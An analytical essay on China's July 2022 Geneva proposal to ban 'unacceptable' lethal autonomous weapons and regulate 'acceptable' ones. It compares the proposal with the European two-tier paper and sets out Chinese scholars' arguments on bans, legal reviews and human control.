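# Chinese commentary on China's 2022 proposal to divide autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable"

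## What did China propose in July 2022?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. States have not agreed on a more exact definition, according to *What are LAWS?* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). At UN talks in Geneva in July 2022, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Under the proposal, an unacceptable system has all five of these characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution. In 2022 and 2023, Chinese scholars and think tanks debated the same questions, often without mentioning the proposal.

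### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. It entered into force in December 1983 and had 125 member states by 2019, according to *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN*, an article on the news site Scoop. The treaty's protocols contain the bans and restrictions on particular weapons, such as mines or blinding lasers.

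States put LAWS on the CCW's agenda in 2013 and have discussed them since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to every member state, to non-members, and to international and non-governmental organisations. It decides by consensus. The Japanese scholar Iwamoto (2023), in *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations*, stresses that consensus requires a willingness to compromise and differs from a right of veto, but says Russia used it as a veto in 2022.

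Nearly every delegation judges these weapons by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared the states' papers and found three duties in most of them. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take all feasible steps to spare civilians.

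### The text of the 2022 paper

China circulated its paper in July as an "Unofficial Translation". The UN reissued it on 9 August, with numbered paragraphs, as China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), document CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. The paper has only fifteen paragraphs.

China opened by saying that LAWS can be a tool of national security as well as a humanitarian concern, and asked for a balance between the two. It then called definition the key to any practical control measure. It said the GGE should discuss only "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", because civilian and military uses share much of the technology and a broader discussion would only produce more disagreement. On this view, a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is, because its autonomy plays no part in killing.

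China also wanted the GGE to distinguish between remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, between offensive and defensive weapons, and between weapons used against equipment and those used against people. But China did not use these distinctions itself to sort weapons into the two categories.

China based its case for a partial ban on what it called the "killing chain", the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action. A machine can take over some links and leave the rest to people. For example, it might search an area and identify vehicles while an officer decides whether to fire. China argued that autonomy at certain links does not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects, so a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully. If this is right, states should not ban autonomy as such, but they need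 a way to identify the dangerous cases.

China's way was to list five "basic characteristics" of an unacceptable system:

- *Lethality*: "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- *Autonomy*: an "absence of human intervention and control" throughout "the entire process of executing a task".
- *Impossibility of termination*: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- *Indiscriminate killing*: the device carries out its mission of killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
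- *Evolution*: by interacting with its environment, the device can "learn autonomously" and expand its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The wording around this list is not quite consistent. The characteristics of an unacceptable system "should include but not limited to" these five, which leaves room for more. Yet China proposed banning systems "with all of the five characteristics". The ban would clearly cover a weapon with all five, but it is much less clear whether it could ever cover a weapon with only four.

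China's delegation clarified part of this on 25 July, the first day of the session. Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. China replied that the five features belong together and none should be singled out. Iwamoto also reports this exchange, as does Acheson (2022) in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*. Acheson followed the session for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a peace organisation. So the wording "all five" was deliberate, but the reply did little to address Canada's concern, since a weapon without a lethal payload would still fall outside the ban.

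China's suggested model for the ban was the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, the CCW's 1995 prohibition of lasers designed to blind people permanently. China did not specify whether states would have to give up developing and producing unacceptable systems or only using them. It encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, reasoning that the technology is still developing.

An acceptable system, by contrast, may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". China attached three conditions to this. People can use the system in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner; they can suspend it at any time; and it complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law, for which China named distinction, proportionality and precaution. (A lethal system that nobody can stop, but that does choose its targets with care, seems to fit neither category.)

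China proposed that each state regulate the acceptable systems, choosing specific measures and the means of carrying them out according to its "own national situation". It supported "tiered and categorized regulation" but named no tiers. Internationally, it proposed exchanges through case studies, scenario workshops and the sharing of practice. It also called for self-restraint in research and development, human-machine interaction over the whole life of a weapon, training for those who develop and use it, and ethical norms as a priority. According to Iwamoto, the delegation argued again on 27 July that regulation should take account of national circumstances, such as a country's level of technology.

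A month earlier, China had sounded slightly more open to common rules. *Building a foundation to protect humanity* (Varella and Pytlak 2022) reports that China's representative previewed the paper at an informal online meeting in June. Under that version, states would ban unacceptable systems through a new CCW protocol, and the GGE would then work on ways to regulate the acceptable ones, without ruling out a further binding instrument. The July text contains no such prospect for acceptable systems.

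### What was new in it

China had already used the five characteristics in a position paper of April 2018, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7. The American analyst Kania (2018) quoted most of the wording that month in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a later online post, gives the phrase on lethality missing from Kania's quotation, "sufficient payload (charge) for it to be lethal". The 2022 wording differs slightly. "Indiscriminate effect" became "indiscriminate killing", and no way to terminate "the device" became no way to terminate "the operation". Some of these differences may come from translation.

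Delegations in Geneva discussed similar ideas at the April 2018 session. According to the chair's summary (in UNODA's document library), they considered lethality, a "stop button" and self-learning as possible characteristics of LAWS.

In 2018 China used the five characteristics to define LAWS, but in 2022 it used them to identify the weapons that states should ban. Kania pointed out that the 2018 definition excluded any highly autonomous weapon that had even limited human involvement and could tell legitimate from illegitimate targets, as well as any that had a failsafe for shutting it down. The 2022 proposal put many of the weapons excluded in 2018 into a second category, with conditions attached. This category and the tiered regulation that goes with it are the main additions. China said the classification would not hamper further talks on the definition of LAWS.

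*The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, from December 2016, already supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS and named the blinding-laser protocol as the example. The April 2018 paper did not repeat this support, according to Kania, but within days the delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that when campaigners asked about the ban's scope, they were told that China supported a ban on use, "but not development or production". The 2022 paper does not address development or production, which could mean either that China had become more flexible or that it saw no need to repeat itself.

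Much of the language on acceptable systems comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China submitted it to a CCW review conference in December 2021, and its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented it as the country's first proposal on regulating military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). It covers military AI in general and does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but it includes the demand for human control, human suspension "at any time", self-restraint in research and "tiered and categorized regulation". In 2021 China also asked states to treat humans as the final bearers of responsibility and to set up an accountability mechanism for AI, but the 2022 paper includes neither request.

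It is unclear when China first proposed the two categories. Varella and Pytlak report that China's representative said in June 2022 that a past position paper had already proposed "acceptable" and "unacceptable" systems. It is hard to tell which paper he meant, since the 2021 paper uses neither word and Kania's account of the 2018 paper mentions no such division. Others also used this vocabulary. In May 2022, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Power of humanity* (2022) noted growing support for a two-tier approach that would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and limit all others.

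### The European paper and the July session

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden's *Working paper* (2022) proposed another two-tier approach at the same session. It grew out of work in 2021, when, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, a French–German proposal inspired the GGE's chair to suggest separating fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones.

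The seven states would outlaw lethal systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This test has no conditions about whether the weapon learns, whether anyone can stop it or whom it kills. A fully autonomous system that never learns and attacks only tanks could fall under the European ban if it operates outside all human control and command, but not under the Chinese one. The seven also specified that states would have to give up developing, producing, acquiring, deploying and using such weapons. They held that these weapons are already unlawful, whereas China appealed to the weapons' "anti-human characteristics" and to a legal instrument that states have yet to write.

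The European paper is much more detailed about the weapons that remain legal. States would commit to legal reviews, testing, limits on where and for how long a system operates, human approval before any substantial change to its mission, and investigation of alleged violations. Much of the paper covers responsibility and accountability, which China left out. China was stricter on one point, requiring that people can suspend an acceptable system at any time, while the Europeans asked for the ability to deactivate a system "unless technically not feasible". The seven European states did not propose an international supervisor either, and also expected states to put the commitments into practice at national level.

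Acheson wrote that the vast majority of states participating in Geneva supported some two-track approach but still differed over what to prohibit and what to regulate. Acheson's example was China's paper, which took "a different approach" to filling the two categories and treated the five characteristics "as a package". The European position also had critics. Two days later, in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Acheson reported Ireland's objection that "weapons that are illegal are illegal" was not enough to satisfy the group's mandate or the public.

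Later analysts disagree slightly on how far China went. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a survey of 2022 for SIPRI's yearbook, Boulanin grouped the Chinese and European papers together. Both assume that existing humanitarian law is insufficient, but in Boulanin's reading neither expressly demands a binding instrument, as Chile and Mexico did. Anand and Puscas count China among those calling for new law. The Chinese text supports this reading only for unacceptable systems, and in soft terms: states "could consider" the laser example and work towards a legal instrument.

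The report that the GGE adopted on 29 July reflected neither paper. The chair's draft had contained language on possible limits and on human control, but Russia, Cuba and to some extent India objected to most of it, and delegations struck out the substantive conclusions before adoption. Boulanin writes that they could agree only to "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023.

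## How did Chinese scholars justify banning only some autonomous weapons?

Chinese scholars who published on these weapons in early 2023 mostly argued against a total ban and said little in favor of China's own two categories. *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), published in the March issue of the journal *China Science and Technology Forum*, made the fullest case against a total ban. Two of its four authors, Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi, worked at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Feng Ziwen was at the City University of Macau, and Chen Jin was at Tsinghua's school of economics and management. In the same month, Pan Kun, a doctoral student in law at the Beijing Institute of Technology, made a legal argument against a total ban in *Study on the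 regulation of lethal autonomous weapons by international law* (Pan, 2023).

Neither article looks like a reply to the 2022 proposal. The journal received Zhu and colleagues' manuscript on 29 April 2022, three months before China circulated the proposal. They revised the manuscript later, since it counts CCW meetings up to August 2022, but they did not add the proposal. Pan's article went online on 7 March 2023 without a submission date, but its manuscript number begins with 211129, which may stand for 29 November 2021. Pan's abstract deals with LAWS in general and mentions neither the proposal nor China's 2018 definition. The two articles are therefore better evidence of what Chinese scholars already thought than of how they received the proposal.

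### What would a total ban forbid?

Zhu and colleagues mainly object that it is unclear what a total ban would cover. Autonomous weapons have no widely accepted definition, so campaigners cannot tell states which technologies to give up, and governments could hardly implement a ban. China similarly called definition the key to any practical control measure.

But a treaty can describe autonomous weapons by what they do instead of listing technologies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does this in its position paper *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的立场* ("ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems"). In its description, someone switches the weapon on, and it starts an attack by itself when the data from its sensors fit a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

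On this basis the ICRC recommends two prohibitions. One would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other would cover the use of autonomous weapons against people. States can dispute where these lines fall, but they do not need to agree on a list of technologies first. (The ICRC is not asking for a total ban either. Its paper shows that a general definition is possible, which leaves open whether states should ban everything that fits it.)

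Partial bans have the same problem with definitions. A state that wants to outlaw only the worst systems still has to say what makes them the worst, and China left the criteria for autonomy and evolution to later work. Article 36, a British campaign group, criticised the seven European states' phrase "completely outside human control" on this ground, arguing that it "fails to draw a useful normative boundary". China's wording, an absence of human control during the entire process, is close to the European one. The lack of a definition is therefore a reason to draft any ban carefully, but it gives little reason to prefer a narrow ban to a wide one.

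Zhu and colleagues also argue that a hasty total ban would hold back civilian AI and the growth it brings to the digital economy. They give no example or estimate of this effect. The worry arises because the same technology can have civilian and military uses. Software that helps a delivery drone avoid pedestrians could also help a weapon find them. China made a related point in 2022 about the right to use the technology peacefully.

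A ban on certain algorithms could do much more damage than a ban on finished weapons, which might do very little. Zhu and colleagues themselves cite the American analyst Greg Allen, who compared AI with biological and chemical weapons because they too come from dual-use technology. States banned both kinds of weapon while keeping civilian biology and chemistry legal. However, chemical companies accept declarations and inspections as part of the chemical weapons ban, and an equivalent for software might be a much heavier burden, if it worked at all.

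### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners against autonomous weapons hoped to repeat the success of the landmine treaty. Zhu and colleagues write that seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York in October 2012, and that several of its leaders had campaigned to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign had since grown to 151 organisations from 63 countries.

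The scholars doubted that the method used to ban landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers would work for autonomous weapons. Those earlier weapons were easy to identify, but nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. Autonomous weapons are also expected to give a greater military advantage than mines, so more states will resist giving them up. Earlier campaigners put governments under pressure at home and abroad with casualty figures and photographs of maimed people, while opponents of autonomous weapons had no clear evidence of a humanitarian disaster.

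The last of these reasons is the weakest. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale, so states do not always wait for victims before banning a weapon. The lack of evidence may also be temporary. Mako (2026), in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, writes that armies have used AI-enabled drones and targeting platforms with significant autonomous functions in recent conflicts.

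The point about military advantage is harder to answer, but it concerns only what states will accept. It does not show that a narrow ban would be better if states would accept a wide one. Zhu and colleagues describe how a government can reduce the moral pressure without giving up its weapons. It can say that better technology will make them more lawful, deploy them in the deep sea far from people, or publish AI principles and promise restraint. They see these choices as part of a contest between great powers over who writes the rules, most visibly between China and the United States. They do not apply this analysis to any Chinese document, but it could apply to the 2022 paper's passages on self-restraint and ethical norms.

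The blinding-laser protocol, which China took as its model, allows armies to use lasers for measuring distance or marking targets, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. It is therefore a precedent for banning one dangerous part of a technology and keeping the rest. The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons but not their development. If China meant its "example" literally, its ban on unacceptable systems would also let states develop them, which would match what China's delegation told campaigners in 2018.

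Zhu Rongsheng used the same precedent for a different purpose in a CISS report of 4 January 2023. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), wrote that one could see the laser protocol as a "victory" of moral politics over power politics. But they noted that the laser ban is very limited, since states might still use high-energy lasers to attack satellites, for example, and they warned readers not to infer from it that states would also ban LAWS completely. They thought states might agree on a new protocol for autonomous weapons, under moral pressure from campaigners and a group of thirteen developing countries, but doubted that it would meet the group's strict demands for human control.

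Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su wrote after the July session but discuss China's 2021 position paper, not its 2022 one, so they were not commenting on China's use of the precedent. Their use of it is still compatible with China's. China needs the protocol to show that states can agree on a limited ban, and the three scholars deny only that it makes a total ban likely.

The comparison is still awkward for China. The protocol covers a laser based only on what it was designed to do, whereas China's ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics, and China itself wanted more specific criteria for two of them. In their March 2023 article, Zhu and colleagues attributed the laser ban's success partly to its clarity about what was banned. By that standard, China's category of unacceptable weapons was not yet ready for a treaty.

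### Defensive weapons and weapons that evolve

Zhu and colleagues present the option of restricting offensive autonomous weapons and allowing defensive ones, which China's paper raises only as a topic for discussion. They take it from Armin Krishnan's article *Automating War* (2009). The argument is that defensive autonomous weapons increase an attacker's losses and so make an attack less attractive. Unmanned weapons are also cheaper than traditional large ones, so leaders could cut their military budgets and encourage other countries to do the same. This would ease the security dilemma, in which each state arms itself for safety and frightens the others into arming too.

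The authors admit that no weapon is purely offensive or defensive. They suggest setting standards for range, amount of ammunition and degree of autonomy. A defensive weapon would have a short range, carry little ammunition and lack the abilities an attacking weapon needs. An offensive weapon would have a long range, carry a lot of ammunition and use advanced AI.

Existing air defences fit these standards badly. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su mention three American examples, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship system and the Patriot missile, which help people aim at incoming fire. All three mainly protect ships, troops or cities. Yet the Phalanx fires thousands of rounds a minute, the Patriot can hit aircraft many tens of kilometres away, and such systems need a lot of automation because there is little time to react. A small attack drone may fly only a few kilometres and carry a single warhead, so judging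 by range and ammunition would class the drone, rather than these systems, as defensive.

Zhu and colleagues add that states would find it easier to agree on banning the offensive weapons, since these are expensive and difficult to build. This is hard to reconcile with their remarks on landmines, because if military value makes states resist a ban, they should most strongly resist banning the weapons with the longest reach and the best AI.

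China's two categories would also give different results from the standards that Zhu and colleagues describe. Under those standards, a long-range, heavily armed bomber that chooses its own targets would be an obvious candidate for prohibition. China could accept the same bomber if it met the conditions for acceptable systems.

The scholars come closest to the government on weapons that evolve by themselves. Zhu and colleagues, again drawing on Krishnan, write that autonomous weapons which evolve or replicate themselves have escaped human control. They argue that armed forces in particular must not use such a "super artificial intelligence", because nobody can predict what it will do. They allow no exceptions, which makes this the clearest case for a ban in their article. Their rule is stricter than China's, which would not ban a weapon that rewrites its own behaviour but still has a working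 off switch. They do not say how much learning counts as evolution, though they surely do not mean to ban a drone that learns to correct for the wind.

Zhu and colleagues' own recommendation is more modest than any of these bans. They would rather discuss situations in which armies might use the weapons than a technology that keeps changing. For instance, an AI weapon attacking troops near a dam might cause it to collapse and flood civilians downstream. States could agree on rules for such a case without first defining LAWS. China similarly proposed case studies and scenario workshops, but for exchanging experience rather than as the basis of an agreement.

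The authors also point out that verification would be difficult. A state can secretly attack an enemy's sensors, corrupt the enemy's data or label its own military sites as civilian. They ask how anyone would check compliance with a treaty that banned these tricks, and leave the question to other scholars and policymakers.

### Two legal arguments

Pan starts from existing international law, which has one set of rules on when states may go to war and another on how they must fight. Pan sees LAWS as weapons and equipment whose core feature is the AI inside them, and accepts that they strain this law in three areas: individual human rights, the right to peace and humanity's "military sovereignty". But Pan concludes that a total ban is hard to achieve and that the reasons for it are insufficient.

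Pan would instead forbid states from adding AI to weapons that are already illegal, and would improve the legal review of lawful weapons equipped with AI. States would conclude new treaties only on specific issues, taking into account their security interests and constitutional limits. Pan names two such treaties, a "rebalancing agreement" on upgrading nuclear weapons with AI and a ban on fully autonomous AI in the supreme command system of the armed forces. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that China and the United States could both agree not to hand nuclear command and control to AI.

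Pan draws the line by the weapon's legal status and the level of command where the AI sits, while China draws it by how the device behaves. Pan would ban an AI system that directed a whole army but carried no warhead, whereas China's proposal covers only platforms with a lethal payload. Pan has no special rule for a weapon with all five of China's characteristics, but a legal reviewer would have to reject it because it kills indiscriminately, which humanitarian law already forbids.

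The rule about illegal weapons adds little, since a chemical shell is illegal with or without AI. Most of the work in Pan's scheme therefore falls to the reviews. Li Qiang and Xie Dan, two Chinese specialists in military law, set out what these involve in *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law* (2019), a post on the ICRC's blog. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether the law would prohibit its use. Li and Xie list four questions for the reviewer:

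- Does a specific treaty prohibit the weapon?
- Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
- Is it likely to have the effects of an indiscriminate attack?
- Does it accord with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

Each state answers these questions for itself. Mako writes that China, much like other major powers, reveals very little about its reviews, so outsiders can hardly check whether the reviews restrain anyone. Pan says a better review procedure would be easier to obtain than a total ban. But other states would have to take its results on trust.

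Li and Xie wanted a much wider prohibition than Pan or the Chinese government did. They taught at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. According to the ICRC's profiles, Li sat on an expert board on legal warfare for the Chinese air force, and Xie was once a senior colonel and a judge in the Chinese military's highest court. They wrote in May 2019, three years before the 2022 paper, and discussed AI weapons in general without mentioning China's 2018 definition.

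The scholars argued that states must totally prohibit "highly lethal AI weapons" in both international and national law because the weapons are highly autonomous. They did not expect a machine to respect military necessity and proportionality, because it can hardly recognise whether a person is still willing to fight. They also thought it almost impossible for a machine to understand what the right to life means, since engineers can repair and reprogram it many times but a person has only one life. In their view, non-lethal AI weapons might still be permissible.

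Li and Xie's proposed ban rests on only two of China's five characteristics, lethality and autonomy, so it would cover a weapon that people can stop and that never learns. They conceded that their reasoning might not persuade, because it is essentially ethical and not legal. Pan's complaint about insufficient reasons is therefore partly justified, at least from a lawyer's perspective. The complaint applies less to Li and Xie's other proposal, a new convention with design standards for AI weapons. The convention would make states responsible for the design and programming of highly autonomous weapons, and for making or transferring weapons in breach of international law. China's 2022 paper has no comparable provisions.

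### The two categories by name

None of these authors defends the "unacceptable" and "acceptable" categories by name, and such a defence is hard to find in Chinese journals from 2022 and 2023. The closest texts came later. A 2024 CISS glossary of AI terms quoted China's proposal for the two categories alongside the killing-chain argument against a general ban.

*On the Humanitarian Regulation of Autonomous Weapons*, an article that probably also dates from 2024, explores "tiered and categorised" regulation, the same phrase China used for acceptable systems. Its abstract credits the underlying classification to Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent campaigner against these weapons, and does not mention China's two categories.

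Chinese diplomats were more willing to defend the government's narrow line. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (*Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, 2023) interviewed delegates who did not regard the five-part definition as narrow.

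## Do the five criteria draw a workable line?

The delegates were answering the most common criticism of the five criteria, that they cover far too few weapons. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode made this criticism of China's 2018 definition of LAWS in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, an English-language journal edited at Tsinghua University. China reused that definition's five characteristics almost word for word in its 2022 proposal, so much of their argument applies to the proposal too.

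### Why support a ban and define it so narrowly?

Qiao-Franco and Bode wanted to explain an apparent contradiction. China has repeatedly supported a legal ban on LAWS, yet it understands LAWS so narrowly that the ban would not cover the uses of AI it considers "beneficial". In an extract from their article in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they write that the definition "sets an extremely high threshold" for the technologies a treaty could regulate.

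Qiao-Franco and Bode combine research on norms, meaning shared ideas of appropriate conduct, with practice theory, which traces such ideas to what people routinely do. On this view, an engineer who designs a weapon to give its operator two seconds to object also helps decide how much human control seems normal. They studied Chinese practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, and interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE. They concluded that these practices compete and pull China's position in different directions.

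The two scholars and three colleagues gave examples of such practices in a comparison of China, Russia and the United States, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. Industrial plans such as "Made in China 2025" push companies and laboratories towards more capable AI. China's defence policy treats military AI as a way to win future "intelligentised" wars. Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901 can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. The government has issued ethical guidelines for civilian AI, but no publicly accessible law against developing autonomous weapons. In Geneva, where the authors observed the GGE, the Chinese delegation showed no clear sense of urgency about a treaty. (Their section on China also relies on the 2018 definition and does not mention the 2022 paper, although they were still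 writing in early 2023.)

These examples show who benefits from a narrow definition, but not that industry or the army influenced its wording, and outsiders cannot see how officials drafted it. The explanation does fit a detail from 2018, when Kania noted that the Chinese military's definition of an "artificial intelligence weapon" was much less strict than the diplomats' definition of LAWS, though the two terms may not mean the same thing. A later study of China's AI governance, *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, also found that norms differ between security, technology and diplomacy, depending on the issues at stake and on who dominates each field.

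Other scholars think the ambiguity is useful to China, whatever its origin. Lin (2024), in *AI自主性武器系統之國際規範秩序* ("The international normative order of AI autonomous weapon systems"), calls China's stance contradictory because it would ban the use of these weapons but supports developing them. Lin argues that this vagueness helps keep a workable strategic balance possible while states negotiate the rules. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped Chinese official, military and academic writing on military AI in general, and also found a "strategic use of ambiguity". The two explanations are compatible, since agencies that disagree may settle on a vague text that diplomats then find convenient.

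Lin teaches in Taiwan and published in a Taiwanese journal. Mainland journals from 2022 and 2023 seem to contain no article that criticises the five criteria directly.

### The delegates' reply

The Chinese delegates told Qiao-Franco and Bode that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, the definition describes weapons that China might have to face.

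According to Bode and colleagues, this worried China because its analysts had watched the United States defeat Iraq quickly in the First Gulf War and use drones across the Middle East after 2001. Many also saw the United States as the forerunner in military AI and robotics. A ban could hold back this stronger rival. In Bode and colleagues' reading, China cares mainly about such geopolitical risks, unlike the campaigners who also want a ban.

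The delegates' forecast has held up fairly well. In Radboud University's later interview *When AI Pulls the Trigger*, Qiao-Franco describes munitions that can track down a target, circle it and decide when to strike, and says armies already use them in war.

But the forecast does not refute the criticism, because the absence of oversight is only one of the five criteria a weapon must meet to be banned. An American weapon that found and attacked targets on its own would still escape the ban if, for instance, it never learned anything new. If the delegates wanted protection from American weapons, this definition would give them very little. Its one advantage is what Bode and colleagues call "conceptual clarity", since a state that accepted the ban could be fairly sure of keeping its existing air defences.

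### Counting the combinations

None of these authors counts the cases the criteria create. The count below is only an illustration, but it gives an idea of how many fall between China's two categories.

If a weapon either has or lacks each of the five characteristics, there are 32 possible combinations, 16 of them lethal. The ban covers only the combination with all five. China's conditions for acceptable weapons settle every characteristic other than lethality and evolution, so at most two of the lethal combinations can be acceptable. China also requires acceptable weapons to be "reliable" and "manageable", and if a weapon that learns beyond human expectations cannot be both, the maximum falls to one. At least 13 lethal combinations are therefore neither banned nor acceptable.

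Thirteen out of 16 is the share of possible combinations that fit neither category, not the share of real weapons. The characteristics overlap, so some combinations may not exist. For example, an off switch is arguably a form of human control. If so, a weapon without any human control cannot also be one that people can stop, which rules out four of the 13. Other combinations describe ordinary weapons that nobody would call autonomous, such as an artillery shell, which a gunner aims and nobody can stop once it is fired.

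"Autonomy" is also probably not a yes-or-no matter. China defines it as an absence of human control during "the entire process" of a task, but did not specify whether that process includes the launch. If it does, hardly any weapon qualifies, because a person almost always decides to launch it. Lin reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Dan Saxon that, strictly speaking, no weapon has humans fully "out of the loop", because people choose when and where to deploy it and set its parameters. If the process begins only after the launch, many existing missiles come close to meeting the criterion.

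The table shows what this means in practice by applying the criteria to four imaginary loitering munitions. A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, circles over an area, searches for a target and attacks once it finds one.

| Loitering munition | Lethal | No human control | No way to stop it | Kills regardless of target | Evolves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator watches each attack and can call it off | yes | no | no | no | no | acceptable, if its use is lawful |
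| It has no radio link and attacks only military radars | yes | yes | yes | no | no | neither |
| It has no radio link and attacks anything that moves | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | neither |
| It has no radio link, attacks anything that moves and learns beyond expectations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | banned |

The munition that its operator can call off is harder to classify than it seems, because it depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer suspend the attack "at any time", and the weapon stops being acceptable in mid-flight. Designers could make it return or crash when it loses contact, which would preserve some control. China asked states to take "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" into account when they regulate acceptable weapons, but did not say whether a weapon has to withstand jamming to count as acceptable.

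The munition that nobody can call off is harder to classify. It fails a condition for acceptable weapons, but the ban does not cover it because it does not learn. If the ban really requires all five characteristics, it does not cover even the version that attacks anything that moves. It is hard to see why learning should decide the matter here, since fixed software makes the weapon no safer for a pedestrian in its path.

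### A ban on weapons that are already unlawful

The law already bars armies from using a weapon that kills regardless of its target, because however carefully they plan, they cannot meet the duty of distinction with it.

China's ban would cover only indiscriminate weapons, because a weapon must meet all five criteria to be banned. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the ban, taken literally, would not outlaw the use of any weapon that armies may lawfully use today. The other four criteria only make the ban narrower. For instance, an indiscriminate weapon with an off switch would be exempt from the new treaty, although its use would remain illegal under existing law.

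A treaty could still be worthwhile, because it could forbid states to develop or transfer such weapons, if they agreed to go that far, and would spare them from arguing about each weapon separately. According to Bode and colleagues, China itself has questioned whether national reviews of new weapons are sufficient. But a state with this worry would normally want to ban weapons whose legality is in doubt, such as one that recognises tanks well in open country and badly in a town. China's list of unacceptable weapons leaves these out. Kania warned in 2018 that a ban on this model could be merely symbolic, while implicitly legitimising weapons that lack one of the characteristics.

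### How much learning is evolution?

China left two of the criteria unfinished, autonomy and evolution, and evolution is the harder to measure. The 2022 paper does not specify how far a weapon must exceed human expectations, or whose expectations count. An engineer who has watched a system learn for two years may expect behaviour that surprises the officer who uses it. The criterion also seems to reward low standards, because a weapon is unlikely to exceed the expectations of a developer who expects almost anything from it.

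Timing is another difficulty, because reviewers examine a weapon before the army uses it but can't know that it has exceeded expectations until it does. They would need an indirect test, such as whether the software can change its own targeting rules in the field. But it isn't clear what counts as a change. A drone's trained model could stay the same while stored notes about earlier missions alter its later choices. In a comment under *China's position on autonomous weapons*, one reader asks whether the criterion is too vague for systems with this kind of external memory. Software that learns only in the laboratory, between missions, is just as hard to classify.

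The 2022 paper makes the line harder to find by also listing better "adaptability to complex dynamic environment" among the main purposes of autonomy. A weapon that adapts to its surroundings serves one of those purposes, but one that adapts too much meets the evolution criterion for an unacceptable weapon. China doesn't say how much adaptation is too much.

The ICRC's test, whether people can sufficiently understand and predict a weapon's effects, avoids this problem. It also contains vague words, such as "sufficiently", but reviewers can at least apply it before the weapon is in use. It also covers a system that never changes but is too complicated for anyone to predict what it will do.

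### Human control at machine speed

Apart from these problems with the ban, the acceptable category has its own weakness, because it depends on human control and people may be too slow to exercise it.

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su raised this problem in their CISS report of January 2023. They discuss human control in general and do not mention the 2022 categories. For the report they used GGE documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and notes from six GGE meetings, but the argument about speed comes mainly from American writing on "hyperwar", combat that moves faster than people can react. Great powers that want to keep their military advantage may give machines more authority to fire. The authors then describe three ways in which accidents could follow:

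- Armies under competitive pressure deploy AI systems that are not safe or stable enough, and these fail on a complex battlefield.
- People come to rely on the machine's advice and make wrong decisions because of it.
- Weapons mistakenly strike dams, power stations or hospitals, since the great powers have not agreed on how AI may be used around such sensitive targets.

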